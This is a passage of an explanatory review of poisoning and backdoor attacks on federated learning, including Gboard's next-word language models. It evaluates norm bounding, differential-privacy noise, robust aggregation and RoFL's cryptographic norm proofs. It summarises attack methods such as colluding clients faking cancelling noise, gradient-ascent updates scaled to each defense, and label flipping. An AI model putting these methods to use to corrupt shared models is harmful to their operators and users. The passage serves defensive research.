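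Clipping works well against attackers who rely on large updates, and noise seems to help against those who keep their updates small. But even at z = 1, roughly one in seven marked attacks in this experiment was still classified as normal traffic.

### Why does weak noise guarantee nothing?

Privacy budgets add up across rounds, so in the simplest accounting, a budget of 1 per round totals 300 after 300 rounds. More careful accounting gives a lower total, and drawing few clients per round lowers it further, but every round still adds to it. Naseri and colleagues point out that weak differential privacy adds noise in each round without tracking how much of the budget earlier rounds used.

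The noise in the 2019 experiment was probably tiny by this measure. The description by Sun and colleagues fits a server that added noise to either the sum or the average of the updates, and 0.025 could be the noise's standard deviation or its variance. With a bound of 5 and 30 clients, z for the sum is 0.005 if 0.025 is the standard deviation and 0.03 if it is the variance. For the average, z is 0.15 or 0.95. Only 0.95 is close to the noise scale of 1 that Naseri and colleagues used on EMNIST for a budget of 8, and all four values are well below the 2.5 they used for a budget of 3.

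*PVBRF-ID* gives total privacy budgets of 112.6, 41.3 and 16.9 for its three noise levels after only 30 rounds. Even under the smallest, one client could make some result about 20 million times as likely. The paper therefore calls its noise a heuristic defense and does not claim differential privacy.

Naseri and colleagues also tested how well weak noise protects privacy. They ran a membership attack, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, a malicious client guessed right 75% of the time without a defense, 74% with norm bounding and 71% with weak differential privacy. Full local and central differential privacy lowered this to 55% and 52% respectively, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

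A proper budget wouldn't prove much about backdoors either. The guarantee is for a single client, and k colluding clients multiply the budget by k. With B = 3 and 11 attackers, the factor of 20 becomes e³³, or about 200 trillion. Central differential privacy therefore can't formally rule out a successful backdoor by even the small group of attackers in the 0.33% handwriting experiment. The evidence for any protection that noise gives against such groups is experimental and covers only the attacks that researchers have tried.

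### Attacks on noise that clients add themselves

Local differential privacy is also weak because the server relies on each client to add its own noise, and an attacker who controls a client's software can leave it out. Naseri and colleagues found that this made the backdoor stronger than it was without differential privacy, because the noise hampered the honest clients' training but not the attacker's.

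If an attacker leaves out the noise, its clean update stands out among the noisy ones. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) presents an attack that avoids this problem. Malicious clients in the same round agree on fake noise that looks real in each update but cancels out in the sum, so it doesn't weaken the backdoor in the averaged model.

They tested full privacy noise added by the clients on four datasets, with a default privacy budget of 5 for handwritten digits and tweets and 20 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. By default, 20% of the clients were malicious, which meant 6 of the 30 chosen each round from a population of 120. Against six defenses that look for suspicious updates, including Multi-Krum, the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. Attackers who added noise honestly succeeded 57.5% of the time, and those who added none succeeded 51.9% of the time.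 In one run on handwritten digits, Multi-Krum kept 97% of the malicious updates and only 42% of the honest ones.

Even attackers who followed the privacy rules often succeeded when there were enough of them. On the digits, with a privacy budget of 5 and no other defense, their success rate was 41% with two attackers per round and 97% with six. Naseri and colleagues reported only 10% for local noise on EMNIST, but they used a stricter budget and a single attacker among 24 clients per round.

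Some of the models in these tests had low accuracy. With the default settings, accuracy was roughly 60% on the two-class tweet task, and in runs with random client sampling it never exceeded about 36% on CIFAR-10. Backdoors in these models are less worrying because nobody would deploy them. The digit models don't have this problem, since their accuracy was about 90%.

Li and colleagues also tested server-side noise as a defense. Enough of it cut the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 42.5%, but main-task accuracy fell from 88.2% to 11.2%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Honest updates in this test carried noise from both the client and the server, while the attackers' noise cancelled out. We therefore can't infer from this test how light server noise would work when clients add none. Li and colleagues say that their attack has no client noise to imitate if only the server adds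 noise.

An earlier study, *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025), tested untargeted poisoning instead of backdoors. The clients again used full local privacy mechanisms. In the main experiments, 2 of 20 clients (10%) were malicious, and later experiments raised the share to as much as about 25%. On handwritten digits, with one common method, the error rate rose from 5% to 85% even when the attackers added the required noise to their updates. Attackers who skipped the noise could reduce the model to guessing.

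The experiments used full differential privacy mechanisms, but the privacy budgets were often loose, at 13 on the digits and 85 on CIFAR-10 for two of the three methods. A budget of 85 guarantees practically nothing. The server also didn't bound the norm of whole updates. In the strongest attack by Wang and colleagues, the malicious clients send updates calculated to make the average equal a model of their choice. This is again model replacement, which a server-side norm bound restricts.

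Neither study tests the 2019 combination of a norm bound and weak server noise. Both are evidence against a natural way to strengthen it, which is to have every client add enough noise for real privacy and expect that noise to protect against poisoning too.

The attack by Li and colleagues also needs at least two malicious clients in the same round. When they drew clients at random with ε = 5%, about half of the rounds met this condition, and the success rate on digits ranged from 21% to 72% depending on the defense. With ε = 10%, the success rate was at least 81%. With ε = 0.01% and 1,000 clients per round, only about one round in 200 would include at least two malicious clients.

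## Do simple defenses stop attacks that aim to ruin the whole model?

Making a model worse for everybody is in one way harder than planting a backdoor, because honest clients' updates counteract the damage on every kind of input. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that simple defenses limit the damage to about one percentage point when attackers are as rare as the researchers consider realistic. They also concluded that plain averaging, with no defense, is "highly robust". The evidence is much better for simple defenses than for plain averaging.

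### Which attackers count as realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues sort untargeted attackers by whether they poison data or updates, whether they can see the model in training, and whether they act once or keep adapting. They consider only two of the eight possible combinations practical.

One attacker is a data poisoner, who mislabels the data on compromised phones before training starts and never sees the model being trained. Using the app doesn't reveal that model, because the app runs a separate one. The other is a model poisoner, who breaks into phones, reads the current model whenever the server picks one of them, and designs a new update each time. Other combinations of access and attack make little sense, because anyone who controls the training software can already see the model, and anyone who can see the model would do better to poison updates than data.

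Both attackers know which aggregation rule the server uses, and their compromised clients can share data and updates. Neither can see honest clients' data.

A data poisoner also can't produce every possible update. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its derivative with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no training data can produce a derivative of 50, but a model poisoner can write 50 directly into the update.

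The data poisoner is limited to 0.1% of clients and the model poisoner to 0.01%. Earlier papers on untargeted poisoning typically assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of 50 to 100 clients, and that every client took part in every round. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% of its clients would be 250 million phones.

These limits draw on expert discussions, including a 2020 Google workshop, and Shejwalkar and colleagues also support them with an argument about cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, rent an existing network of hacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid malware scanners and Android's checks for tampered devices, and might need skilled engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Someone with that much access could make more money from stolen passwords,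 advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might reach a double-digit share of clients, but would probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

This argument supports a limit on the number of phones an attacker can buy more than a limit on their share of the population. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones costs $2.5 million and 1% costs $250 million, before any running costs. For an app with a million users, 1% is 10,000 phones and costs $250,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues count systems with only a few thousand clients as cross-device, and the purchase price is hardly an obstacle in systems that small. The comparison with bank fraud also applies mainly to attackers who want money. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves give the example of a company that sabotages a competitor's service, and such a company might pay for a result that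 a ransomware gang would not want.

Fortunately, they also tested 1% and 10%. If a defense works at 1%, it matters much less whether the true figure is 0.01% or 0.1%.

### How the attacks work

All the attacks try to move the server's result as far as possible from what honest clients alone would have produced. Let f be the server's aggregation rule, $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_h$ the honest updates that the attacker can compute from the compromised clients' own data, and Δ′ the malicious update that every attacker in the round sends. The attacker looks for

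$$\max_{\Delta'}\ \big\lVert \operatorname{avg}(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_h)-f(\Delta',\dots,\Delta',\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_h)\big\rVert_2$$

This is a goal for a single round, unlike that of later attacks, which coordinate their pushes over many rounds.

The data poisoner tries to ruin the model by flipping labels. In the static version, the attacker changes each label by a fixed rule. For example, with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, class 2 becomes class 7. In the dynamic version, the attacker trains a substitute model and gives each example the label to which the substitute assigns the lowest probability. The dynamic version works less well if the substitute's architecture differs from the real model's, and a data poisoner may not know the real architecture.

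Shejwalkar and colleagues strengthened both versions by enlarging the poisoned dataset. They pooled the data of all compromised clients, added copies with random noise, and flipped the labels. A client with more data takes more training steps in each round, so its update is larger and more harmful. In their handwriting task, an honest client has about 20 images and makes five passes over them in batches of ten, which takes ten steps. A compromised client with 20,000 images would take 10,000 steps.

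Multi-Krum discards updates that lie far from the others, so the attackers kept their datasets between half and three times the average size and used whichever size did the most damage.

The model poisoner uses gradient ascent. Ordinary training changes the weights in the direction that reduces the model's error, and gradient ascent moves them in the direction that increases it. The attacker then scales the resulting update to suit the defense:

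- Against plain averaging, the attacker multiplies the update by an enormous constant, such as 10²⁰.
- Against norm bounding, the attacker gives the update a length of exactly τ, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The attacker is assumed to know τ.
- Against Multi-Krum, the attacker looks for the largest multiple at which the server still selects all the malicious updates.
- Against the trimmed mean, the attacker tries a range of multiples and keeps the one that shifts the result furthest.

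They also ran three older model-poisoning attacks. "Little Is Enough" adds a small disturbance to the average of the honest updates, in proportion to how much those updates vary. STAT-OPT pushes each entry in the direction opposite to the sign of that average. DYN-OPT chooses a direction to suit the data and then finds the largest push that the defense will accept.

### The three test systems

Companies don't publish the data from their federated systems, so Shejwalkar and colleagues used public datasets split among many simulated clients. Shejwalkar's 2023 dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, includes the same study and lists the settings.

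| Dataset | Task | Clients | Examples per client | Clients per round | Rounds | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 62 handwritten letters and digits | 34,000 | about 20 | 50 | 500 | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of objects in photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6% |
| Purchase | 100 classes of shopping records | 5,000 | about 37 | 25 | 500 | 81.2% |

FEMNIST has only about 3,400 real writers, and the researchers split each writer's images into ten unequal parts to get 34,000 clients. For the other two datasets, they randomly gave each client its own mix of classes.

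These systems are much closer to a real cross-device system than those in earlier work on untargeted poisoning. But none of them uses text, even though the phone keyboard is the standard example of federated learning and norm bounding was weakest on text in the backdoor experiments.

Two of the systems are also too small for the lowest attack level, 0.01% of clients. That is a tenth of a client for CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 clients, and half a client for Purchase, which has 5,000. A single attacker would already be 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 clients. The results at 0.01% for these two systems therefore can't apply to a fixed group of compromised devices, but they could apply to a system in which each client the server picks has a 0.01% chance of being malicious.

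### Plain averaging

The introduction and the results section of the study give different figures for FEMNIST, so the table shows both.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, ε = 0.1% | Model poisoning, ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, introduction | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| FEMNIST, results section | 82.3% | about 77% | about 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

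In the introduction, model poisoning costs FEMNIST ten points and data poisoning two. In the results section, model poisoning costs about two points and data poisoning about five. The discrepancy matters because the two versions disagree about which attack is worse. For data poisoning, the smaller loss seems more plausible. A separate test in the same study found negligible effects on FEMNIST with just as much poisoned data per client and up to ten times as many attackers. (The accuracy on Purchase without an attack also differs, between 85.4% here and 81.2% in the dissertation.)

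It's odd to call these results highly robust. To explain why untargeted attacks matter, Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy drops from 85% to between 78% and 82%, a loss they call significant for a working system. By that standard, the nine points lost on Purchase are significant, and so are the ten lost on FEMNIST if the introduction is right.

### The best-round problem

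There is a bigger problem with how the study measures damage. Its "attack impact" compares the best accuracy reached in any round without an attack with the best accuracy reached in any round under attack:

$$I=\max_t A_t^{\text{clean}}-\max_t A_t^{\text{attacked}}$$

$A_t$ is the accuracy after round t. According to the study, one unclipped attacker is enough to stop further learning under plain averaging. If so, the attacked model may reach its best accuracy before the attack begins.

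The following calculation uses the study's settings but isn't in the study. On FEMNIST, the server picks 50 clients per round for 500 rounds. At ε = 0.01%, each round includes 0.005 attackers on average, by the sampling formula given earlier, so attackers should be picked about 2.5 times in the whole run.

| ε | Compromised clients out of 34,000 | Expected appearances in 500 rounds | Chance of at least one | Half of all runs meet an attacker by round |
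|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.4 | 2.5 | 92% | 139 |
| 0.1% | 34 | 25 | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 1% | 340 | 250 | practically 100% | 2 |

At the level that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning, about 92% of runs would include an attacker and, they say, stop learning. But half of all runs would have about 140 rounds or more of training before any attack. If a model reached 80% accuracy in that time and an attacker then sent an update multiplied by 10²⁰, the final model would be useless, with an accuracy near the 1.6% expected from guessing among 62 characters. The attack impact would be only 2.3 points, because it is calculated from the best round, which came before the attack.

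This would explain how an attack that destroys the model can seem to lower accuracy by two points. It might also explain the conflicting figures for FEMNIST. If the measured loss depends mainly on when the first attacker appears, two runs of the same experiment could easily differ by eight points. This is only a guess, and an editing mistake is just as possible.

In a separate experiment in the dissertation, with 10% of clients compromised, the final model trained with plain averaging had 10.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, and 6.3% on FEMNIST. Shejwalkar writes that some comparisons leave out plain averaging because even one malicious client can jeopardise its performance. This fits the older view that the 2021 study set out to correct.

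The best-round measure has some value, because an operator who tests every new model on trusted data could notice the collapse and resume training from the last good version. If an attacker appears only once every 200 rounds, little training time would be lost. But testing and rolling back is itself a defense, so the result doesn't show that an undefended system is safe. An attacker could also choose a smaller multiplier and do damage that is harder to notice.

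The problem is much less serious for norm bounding. A clipped update can't halt training, because one attacker among 50 clients moves the model by at most τ/50 (with η = 1), and honest clients continue training it in the next round. The 2.5 expected attacker appearances move it by at most τ/20 in total. Accuracy therefore shouldn't collapse after an early peak, and the best and last models should be about equally good. At ε = 10%, nearly every round contains attackers, so a slow decline after an early peak is more plausible, and the losses reported there are best read as minimum estimates of the damage to the final model.

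### Norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean

With a defense in place, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point on any of the three datasets at the realistic levels. At ε = 1%, a hundred times the limit for model poisoners, the effect was still very small, with a loss below one point in most settings according to the paper's introduction and in all settings according to its results section.

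These results are more convincing than those for plain averaging because the attackers had many chances to do damage. With 340 compromised FEMNIST clients, about 40% of rounds include at least one, and attackers are selected around 250 times in all. They also know the rule and, for norm bounding, the exact bound. They still barely reduce accuracy, because honest clients supply about 99% of the updates and no malicious update can be longer than τ.

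At ε = 10%, the defenses begin to fail. Label flipping, which norm bounding resisted at lower levels, becomes effective. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean do no better overall than norm bounding, although theory suggests they should tolerate up to 25% attackers. The attacks damaged the trimmed mean more than norm bounding on FEMNIST, and about equally on CIFAR-10.

A separate experiment in the dissertation shows how bad this can get for the two robust averages. It ran for 2,000 rounds with 25 clients per round. The table gives the final model's accuracy, averaged over clients.

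| Dataset and rule | No attackers | ε = 10% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 84.9% | 56.3% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | 84.7% | 58.8% | 25.6% |
| FEMNIST, trimmed mean | 85.2% | 72.7% | 56.2% |
| FEMNIST, Multi-Krum | 85.2% | 80.9% | 23.7% |

Shejwalkar gave these defenses an advantage by letting the server know the exact share of attackers in every round, which no real server would know. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell by more than 25 points with 10% attackers. The experiment didn't include norm bounding, so it gives no final-model figure for norm bounding to compare with these results.

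All three defenses work when attackers are rare and have trouble when they are common, so norm bounding does not resist attacks much better than robust averaging. The choice depends more on each defense's drawbacks in the great majority of rounds, which contain no attacker.

### What do the defenses cost?

The earlier comparison on CIFAR-10 showed that the three defenses barely reduce accuracy. Some more elaborate rules do worse on the same test. Bulyan, which combines a Krum-style selection with trimming, reaches 81.1% accuracy, and a method in which clients vote only on the sign of each change reaches 35.1%.

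Server computation differs more. For n updates with d entries each, the trimmed mean has to sort the n values of every entry, so its work grows with d·n·log n. The work of Multi-Krum's pairwise comparisons grows with d·n². Shejwalkar and colleagues list norm bounding as growing with d alone, which must mean the cost per update, since the server has to measure all n of them. Counting the whole round for each rule and ignoring constant factors gives these rough ratios:

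| Rule | Growth of the work per round | Relative work, n = 50 | Relative work, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | d·n | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | d·n·log n | about 6 | about 12 |
| Multi-Krum | d·n² | about 25 | about 2,500 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues say that the computation needed with up to 5,000 clients per round "prohibits" rules such as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. That seems too strong, at least for small models. With a million weights and 5,000 clients, Multi-Krum has to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates, which takes tens of trillions of basic operations. A modern graphics processor can do that in seconds. The objection is fair for a model with a billion weights, which would need a thousand times as many operations and about 20 terabytes of memory to hold all the updates at once.

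The trimmed mean doesn't take much compute in either case, so the better reason to prefer norm bounding is that it is easier to combine with secure aggregation.

### Five thousand rounds of slow poisoning

The main experiments last 500 or 1,000 rounds, and a slow attack might need longer. In the 5,000-round test mentioned earlier, each defense faced the model-poisoning attack that was strongest against it, with ε = 0.1%. Norm bounding lost less than five points, and the other two defenses lost nothing.

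If the other settings stayed the same, the single compromised client on CIFAR-10 would have taken part about 125 times, and the 34 on FEMNIST about 250 times in total. The study plots accuracy throughout these runs, so the result doesn't depend on accuracy in the best round. This result is the most direct evidence that norm bounding keeps a model usable under a long attack.

A loss of less than five points could still be significant, since the study's own example of a significant loss starts at three points. However, the attacker in this test controlled ten times the share of clients that the study allows for model poisoning.

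In these runs, older attacks were stronger against norm bounding than the new, more sophisticated gradient-ascent attack. The strongest on CIFAR-10 was STAT-OPT, which pushes against the average of the honest updates, and the strongest on FEMNIST was DYN-OPT. Norm bounding gives every update the same maximum length, so attackers can only choose the direction. The new attack's failure to beat older ones could mean that little damage is possible within the bound, or that nobody had yet found the best direction.

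### Limiting how much data a client can use

Shejwalkar and colleagues also propose defending the model by capping the amount of data each client may train on, which requires no change to the aggregation rule. They argue that 100 times the average is already generous, because a phone can process only a limited amount of data in one short round.

The researchers varied the size of the poisoned dataset from the average to 10,000 times the average. Even at 1,000 times, label flipping had negligible effects on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 when at most 1% of clients were compromised, including under plain averaging. In the talk *On the True Risks of Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, study co-author Houmansadr reports no impact even with 10% of clients compromised. The paper makes the same claim in one place but elsewhere calls the losses under plain averaging "non-trivial and dataset dependent".

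The server can't see how much data a client has, so the client's own software would have to enforce the cap. This works against data poisoners, who don't alter the software, but not against model poisoners, who can ignore the cap and send a made-up update.

A cap of 100 times the average may also be too loose if the server weights updates by the amount of data. One attacker with 2,000 images among 49 honest clients with 20 images each would have about two thirds of the total weight.

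The amount of data honest clients have also affects how much damage attacks do. With ε = 1%, the three defenses stopped almost all the damage when honest clients had 50 images each on CIFAR-10 or 200 each on FEMNIST. More data improves honest clients' updates without improving the attacks. However, Shejwalkar and colleagues found no consistent trend across datasets, and under plain averaging, model poisoning on CIFAR-10 became more damaging as honest clients' datasets grew.

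### Hospitals and banks

Client sampling gives no protection in a cross-silo system because every institution takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning in this setting, using FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 with 50 institutions. They consider model poisoning impractical here because an attacker would have to control a bank's or hospital's systems for a long time. Institutions have contracts and professional security staff, and an institution that attacked its partners would risk criminal liability.

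In this test, each institution collects data from many people, some of whom supply mislabelled data. The researchers either concentrated the malicious people in a few institutions or spread them evenly. The attack had no noticeable effect in either case, even with plain averaging. Houmansadr reports the same result for compromised shares of up to 10%.

The concentrated result is easy to believe. If five of 50 institutions train on bad labels, the other 45 outweigh them.

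The result for the even spread is harder to explain. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that the many honest people in each institution outweigh the few malicious ones, but they also let each malicious person supply 100 times the average amount of data. If 1% of people are malicious, they would supply about half of each institution's data, and at 10% they would supply about 92%. A model trained mostly on wrong labels should learn those labels, unless something about the poisoned examples, such as their added noise, lets it distinguish them from honest ones. Institutions could avoid the problem by rejecting oversized contributions, but in this test they train on everything they receive.

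The test also leaves out a hostile or hacked institution that sends updates of its own design, which is the case that would worry the members of such a system most. With plain averaging, that institution could wreck the model in the first round. With norm bounding and 50 members, it could still move the model by up to τ/50 in every round, while client sampling would make an attacker among millions of phones wait a long time between updates.

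## Can a working system enforce a norm bound, and how is the bound chosen?

A server that can read the updates can clip each one as it arrives. This takes little more computation than averaging and doesn't require comparing updates with each other, as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean do. Clipping is much harder under secure aggregation because the server can't read individual updates.

### Why the server can't clip a hidden update

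In the usual form of secure aggregation, each client adds a random mask to its update, and the masks cancel out in the sum. Suppose three clients have updates of 2, 3 and 4, and masks of 50, −20 and −30. The server receives 52, −17 and −26, which add up to 9. If the third client sends 400 instead of 4, the server receives 370 from it, and the total is 405. Real masks make every possible masked value equally likely, so the 370 wouldn't look suspicious.

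Clients could clip their own updates, but a compromised client will refuse unless it has to prove that it clipped. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described efficient proofs of this kind as an open problem.

### How RoFL checks a hidden update

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, built a system that enforces a norm bound. It relies on commitments. A commitment hides a number, like a sealed envelope, and prevents the sender from changing it afterwards. Multiplying two of RoFL's commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers. A range proof lets the server verify that a hidden number lies within certain limits without learning the number.

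A round goes like this:

1. Each client trains the model, clips its update to τ and rounds every entry to a whole number of 8 or 16 bits.
2. For each entry w, the client picks a mask r and sends the pair $(g^{w}h^{r},\ g^{r})$. Here g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which computing a power is easy but recovering the exponent is practically impossible.
3. The client also commits to the square of each entry. It proves that every entry is within range, that every square matches its entry, and that the squares add up to less than τ².
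4. The server checks the proofs and rejects any client whose proof fails.
5. The server multiplies the remaining commitments and gets $g^{\sum w}h^{\sum r}$. The clients help it recover the sum of the masks, but no single mask. It removes the masks and finds $\sum w$ by searching, which is feasible because the sum is a fairly small number.

Step 3 needs the range check on each entry because the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number. If that prime were 101, an entry of 45 would have the square 2,025, which leaves a remainder of 5. Without the range check, a cheating client could pass off an update of length 45 as one of length about 2.2.

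The server also uses the second half of each pair to check that the masks add up correctly. If they don't, it aborts the round and starts again with other clients, so even rare attackers could cause a lot of delay. With 6,500 clients per round and ε = 0.01%, about 48% of rounds would include at least one attacker who could force a restart.

### What the proofs cost

Lycklama and colleagues trained four models with 48 clients. The table shows the time per round. For the last column, they restricted training to a smaller random subspace, so each update contained fewer numbers.

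| Task | Weights | Secure aggregation only | With norm proofs | With proofs and smaller updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 19,000 | 2 s | 131 s | 26 s |
| CIFAR-10, small model | 62,000 | 2 s | 280 s | 53 s |
| CIFAR-10, large model | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,250 s (extrapolated) | 208 s |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,623 s (extrapolated) | Not reported |

With norm proofs, the smaller updates reduced accuracy on the large CIFAR-10 model from 85% to 82%, so they aren't free.

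In a separate test with 262,000 weights, a client needed 157 seconds to create its proof on a machine with 16 virtual processors and 514 seconds on one with two. It uploaded 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update. The server spent 19 to 20 seconds on each client. Lycklama and colleagues consider this practical, since 75 MB is about the size of a few minutes of HD video.

That seems optimistic for a phone keyboard. Google's smallest next-word models have about 2.4 million weights, and 6,500 phones take part in each round. Upload size and computing time grow in proportion to the number of weights, so each phone would upload nearly 700 MB, and a weak device would take over an hour to produce its proof. The server would need about two weeks on one such 16-processor machine to check a single round. It could split that work among hundreds of machines, but each phone would have to produce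 its own proof.

RoFL has a much faster option that limits an update's largest entry instead of its Euclidean length. The server waits until the clients have committed to their updates and then checks a random selection of entries, which cuts the client's time from 154 seconds to 9. But an update with 262,000 entries can be 512 times as long as its largest entry, so this limit is much looser on how far an attacker can move the model. Checking only some entries doesn't work for the Euclidean length, because a single unchecked entry could exploit the wrap-around.

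Newer schemes reduce some of this overhead. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) lets the server check many clients' proofs together, since much of the calculation is the same for all of them. With about 16,000 entries per update, each additional client adds 15 milliseconds of server time and uploads 660 KB. Per entry, that is roughly an eightieth of RoFL's server time and a seventh of its upload, although the measurements were made on different machines. The client still needs about 15 seconds on one processor thread, which is no better than RoFL per entry. Armadillo can also remove cheating clients and still finish the round.

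Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models, and 16,000 entries is far fewer than a keyboard's language model has. Two newer schemes work differently. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients prove that their update's length is close to a fixed value. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes a proof that doesn't need a separate range proof for every entry.

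### What happens if the bound is too loose or too tight?

Suppose ten clients take part in a round, with η = 1. Nine are honest, and their updates have lengths of 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, the honest updates all point the same way. The tenth client is the attacker, who sends the longest update the bound allows in the opposite direction.

| Norm bound τ | Honest push | Attacker's push | Net movement | Attacker's push relative to honest push |
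|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | −1.00 | −0.10 | 111% |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | −0.15 | 0.75 | 17% |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 11% |

One attacker outweighs nine honest clients when the bound τ is 10. Lowering τ to 0.1 makes the model move in the right direction, but it needs about nine times as many rounds as with a bound of 1.5. Such a tight bound also adds little protection, because once the server clips every update to the same length, the attacker's push stays at one ninth of the honest clients' combined push however low τ goes. Raising the server learning rate η would restore the lost speed but strengthen the attacker just as much, so a low τ is weak evidence of security unless we also know η.

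Lycklama and colleagues saw the same pattern in real training. On handwritten digits, a bound of 10 was too loose to stop an ordinary backdoor, 1.0 stopped it with hardly any loss of accuracy, and 0.1 slowed training unnecessarily. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding bounds were 30, 5 and 1.

### Setting the bound from honest updates

No fixed bound suits every model. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) reports typical update lengths from 0.22 to 135 across six tasks. Updates also usually get shorter as the model converges, which makes a fixed bound loosest late in training, when model replacement works best.

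Andrew and colleagues proposed a rule that follows a chosen quantile of the update lengths. Each client reports one bit, which tells the server whether its update was within the bound. If $b_t$ is the share of clients that were within the bound in round t, and γ is the share the operator wants, the next bound is

$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t\cdot e^{-0.2\,(b_t-\gamma)}$$

With γ = 0.5, the bound settles at the median update norm. If it starts far too low and every update exceeds it, it grows by about 10% per round and reaches ten times its starting value in 23 rounds. The server adds noise to the count of these bits to protect privacy.

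On five of the six tasks, clipping at the median did about as well as the best fixed bound the researchers found afterwards. On the sixth, it scored 51.5, while the best fixed bound scored 56.1.

These experiments had no attackers. An attacker could lie about its bit to loosen the bound, but this would have little effect if the target is the median. If 1% of the clients in a round falsely report that their updates were too long, the bound settles where 50.5% of honest updates fit instead of 50%. A high quantile is riskier, because with γ = 0.9 and more than 10% of the clients lying, $b_t$ can never reach 0.9 and the bound keeps growing.

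Lycklama and colleagues also start from the median, but they ask clients to report the lengths of their updates and set the bound at 1.5 times the median. They worry that using the median itself as the bound would slow training drastically, which doesn't fit well with the results of Andrew and colleagues. The difference may come from tuning, since Andrew and colleagues chose a new server learning rate for each setting.

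With the factor of 1.5, the bound ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on digits. If an operator had fixed it at 0.86, attackers could at some point have sent updates more than five times the median length. The median remains a popular choice. In *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026), for example, the server uses the median length in one round as the bound for the next.

Adaptive rules can also fail in practice. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried one on Google's German next-word model, which then made no progress for 1,000 rounds. They recommend running the adaptive rule on a small scale first, then fixing the bound at the value it finds, which was 5 for British English.

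### Who does the clipping in Gboard?

Google clips Gboard updates because differential privacy requires a limit on each person's contribution. Xu and colleagues describe more than twenty language models trained this way. The noise has a standard deviation seven times the norm bound, which makes it much stronger than in weak differential privacy.

In their algorithms the phone clips its own update, with or without secure aggregation. They state that the privacy guarantee holds for "all well-behaved clients". Relying on the phone to clip is reasonable for privacy, since a phone that skips the clipping mostly endangers its own user's data. It does not protect against poisoning, because an attacker's phone can skip the clipping.

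Google relies on a separate check to keep such clients out. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) report in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* that each phone sends a token that lets the server verify the client's integrity, to protect against botnets. An attacker who gets past this check could send an unclipped update unless the server also measures the update's norm. The server could easily measure it for models trained without secure aggregation, but neither paper describes this step. Neither describes any proof of the norm for models that use secure aggregation.

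The Gboard papers also cast doubt on two assumptions behind the reassuring claim. The first is that attackers need a huge number of phones. Gboard has about a billion installations, but Google trains a separate model for each language and region, and Xu and colleagues estimate that these populations range from 0.8 to 16.6 million devices. In the smallest population, European Portuguese, 0.01% is only 83 phones. These would cost about $2,100 at the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume, plus the cost of breaking into them and passing the integrity check.

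The other assumption is that the server samples clients uniformly. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that Google's older system was more likely to pick devices that were available often or at unpopular times. When it trained a Japanese model over 38 days, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices contributed. The 3,000 rounds had room for 19.5 million contributions, or 0.55 per available device. An attacker who kept hacked phones charging on wi-fi, and got each one picked three times, would have had more than five times the influence expected under uniform sampling. A timer limits how often a phone takes part, but it runs on the phone, so a hacked phone might be able to ignore it.

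Google's newer system, described by Daly and colleagues, largely avoids the enforcement problem. Phones upload encrypted training data, and the training runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that the operator can't look into. Because the server-side program computes every update, a hacked phone can no longer send an update it made itself, though it can still send invented text. Daly and colleagues don't discuss clipping, but their algorithm belongs to the same family as the older one, so the program presumably clips the updates. The system also uses all the uploads equally often, which removes the advantage of phones that are always available.

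This design replaces proofs like RoFL's with trust in the hardware, which has known security weaknesses. Google has used it for models of up to 10 million weights, larger than any in the RoFL or Armadillo tests. None of the three Gboard papers reports how many devices fail the integrity check, whether anyone has tried to poison the keyboard model, or how well the production bounds protect against a backdoor.

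## Which backdoors survive a norm bound?

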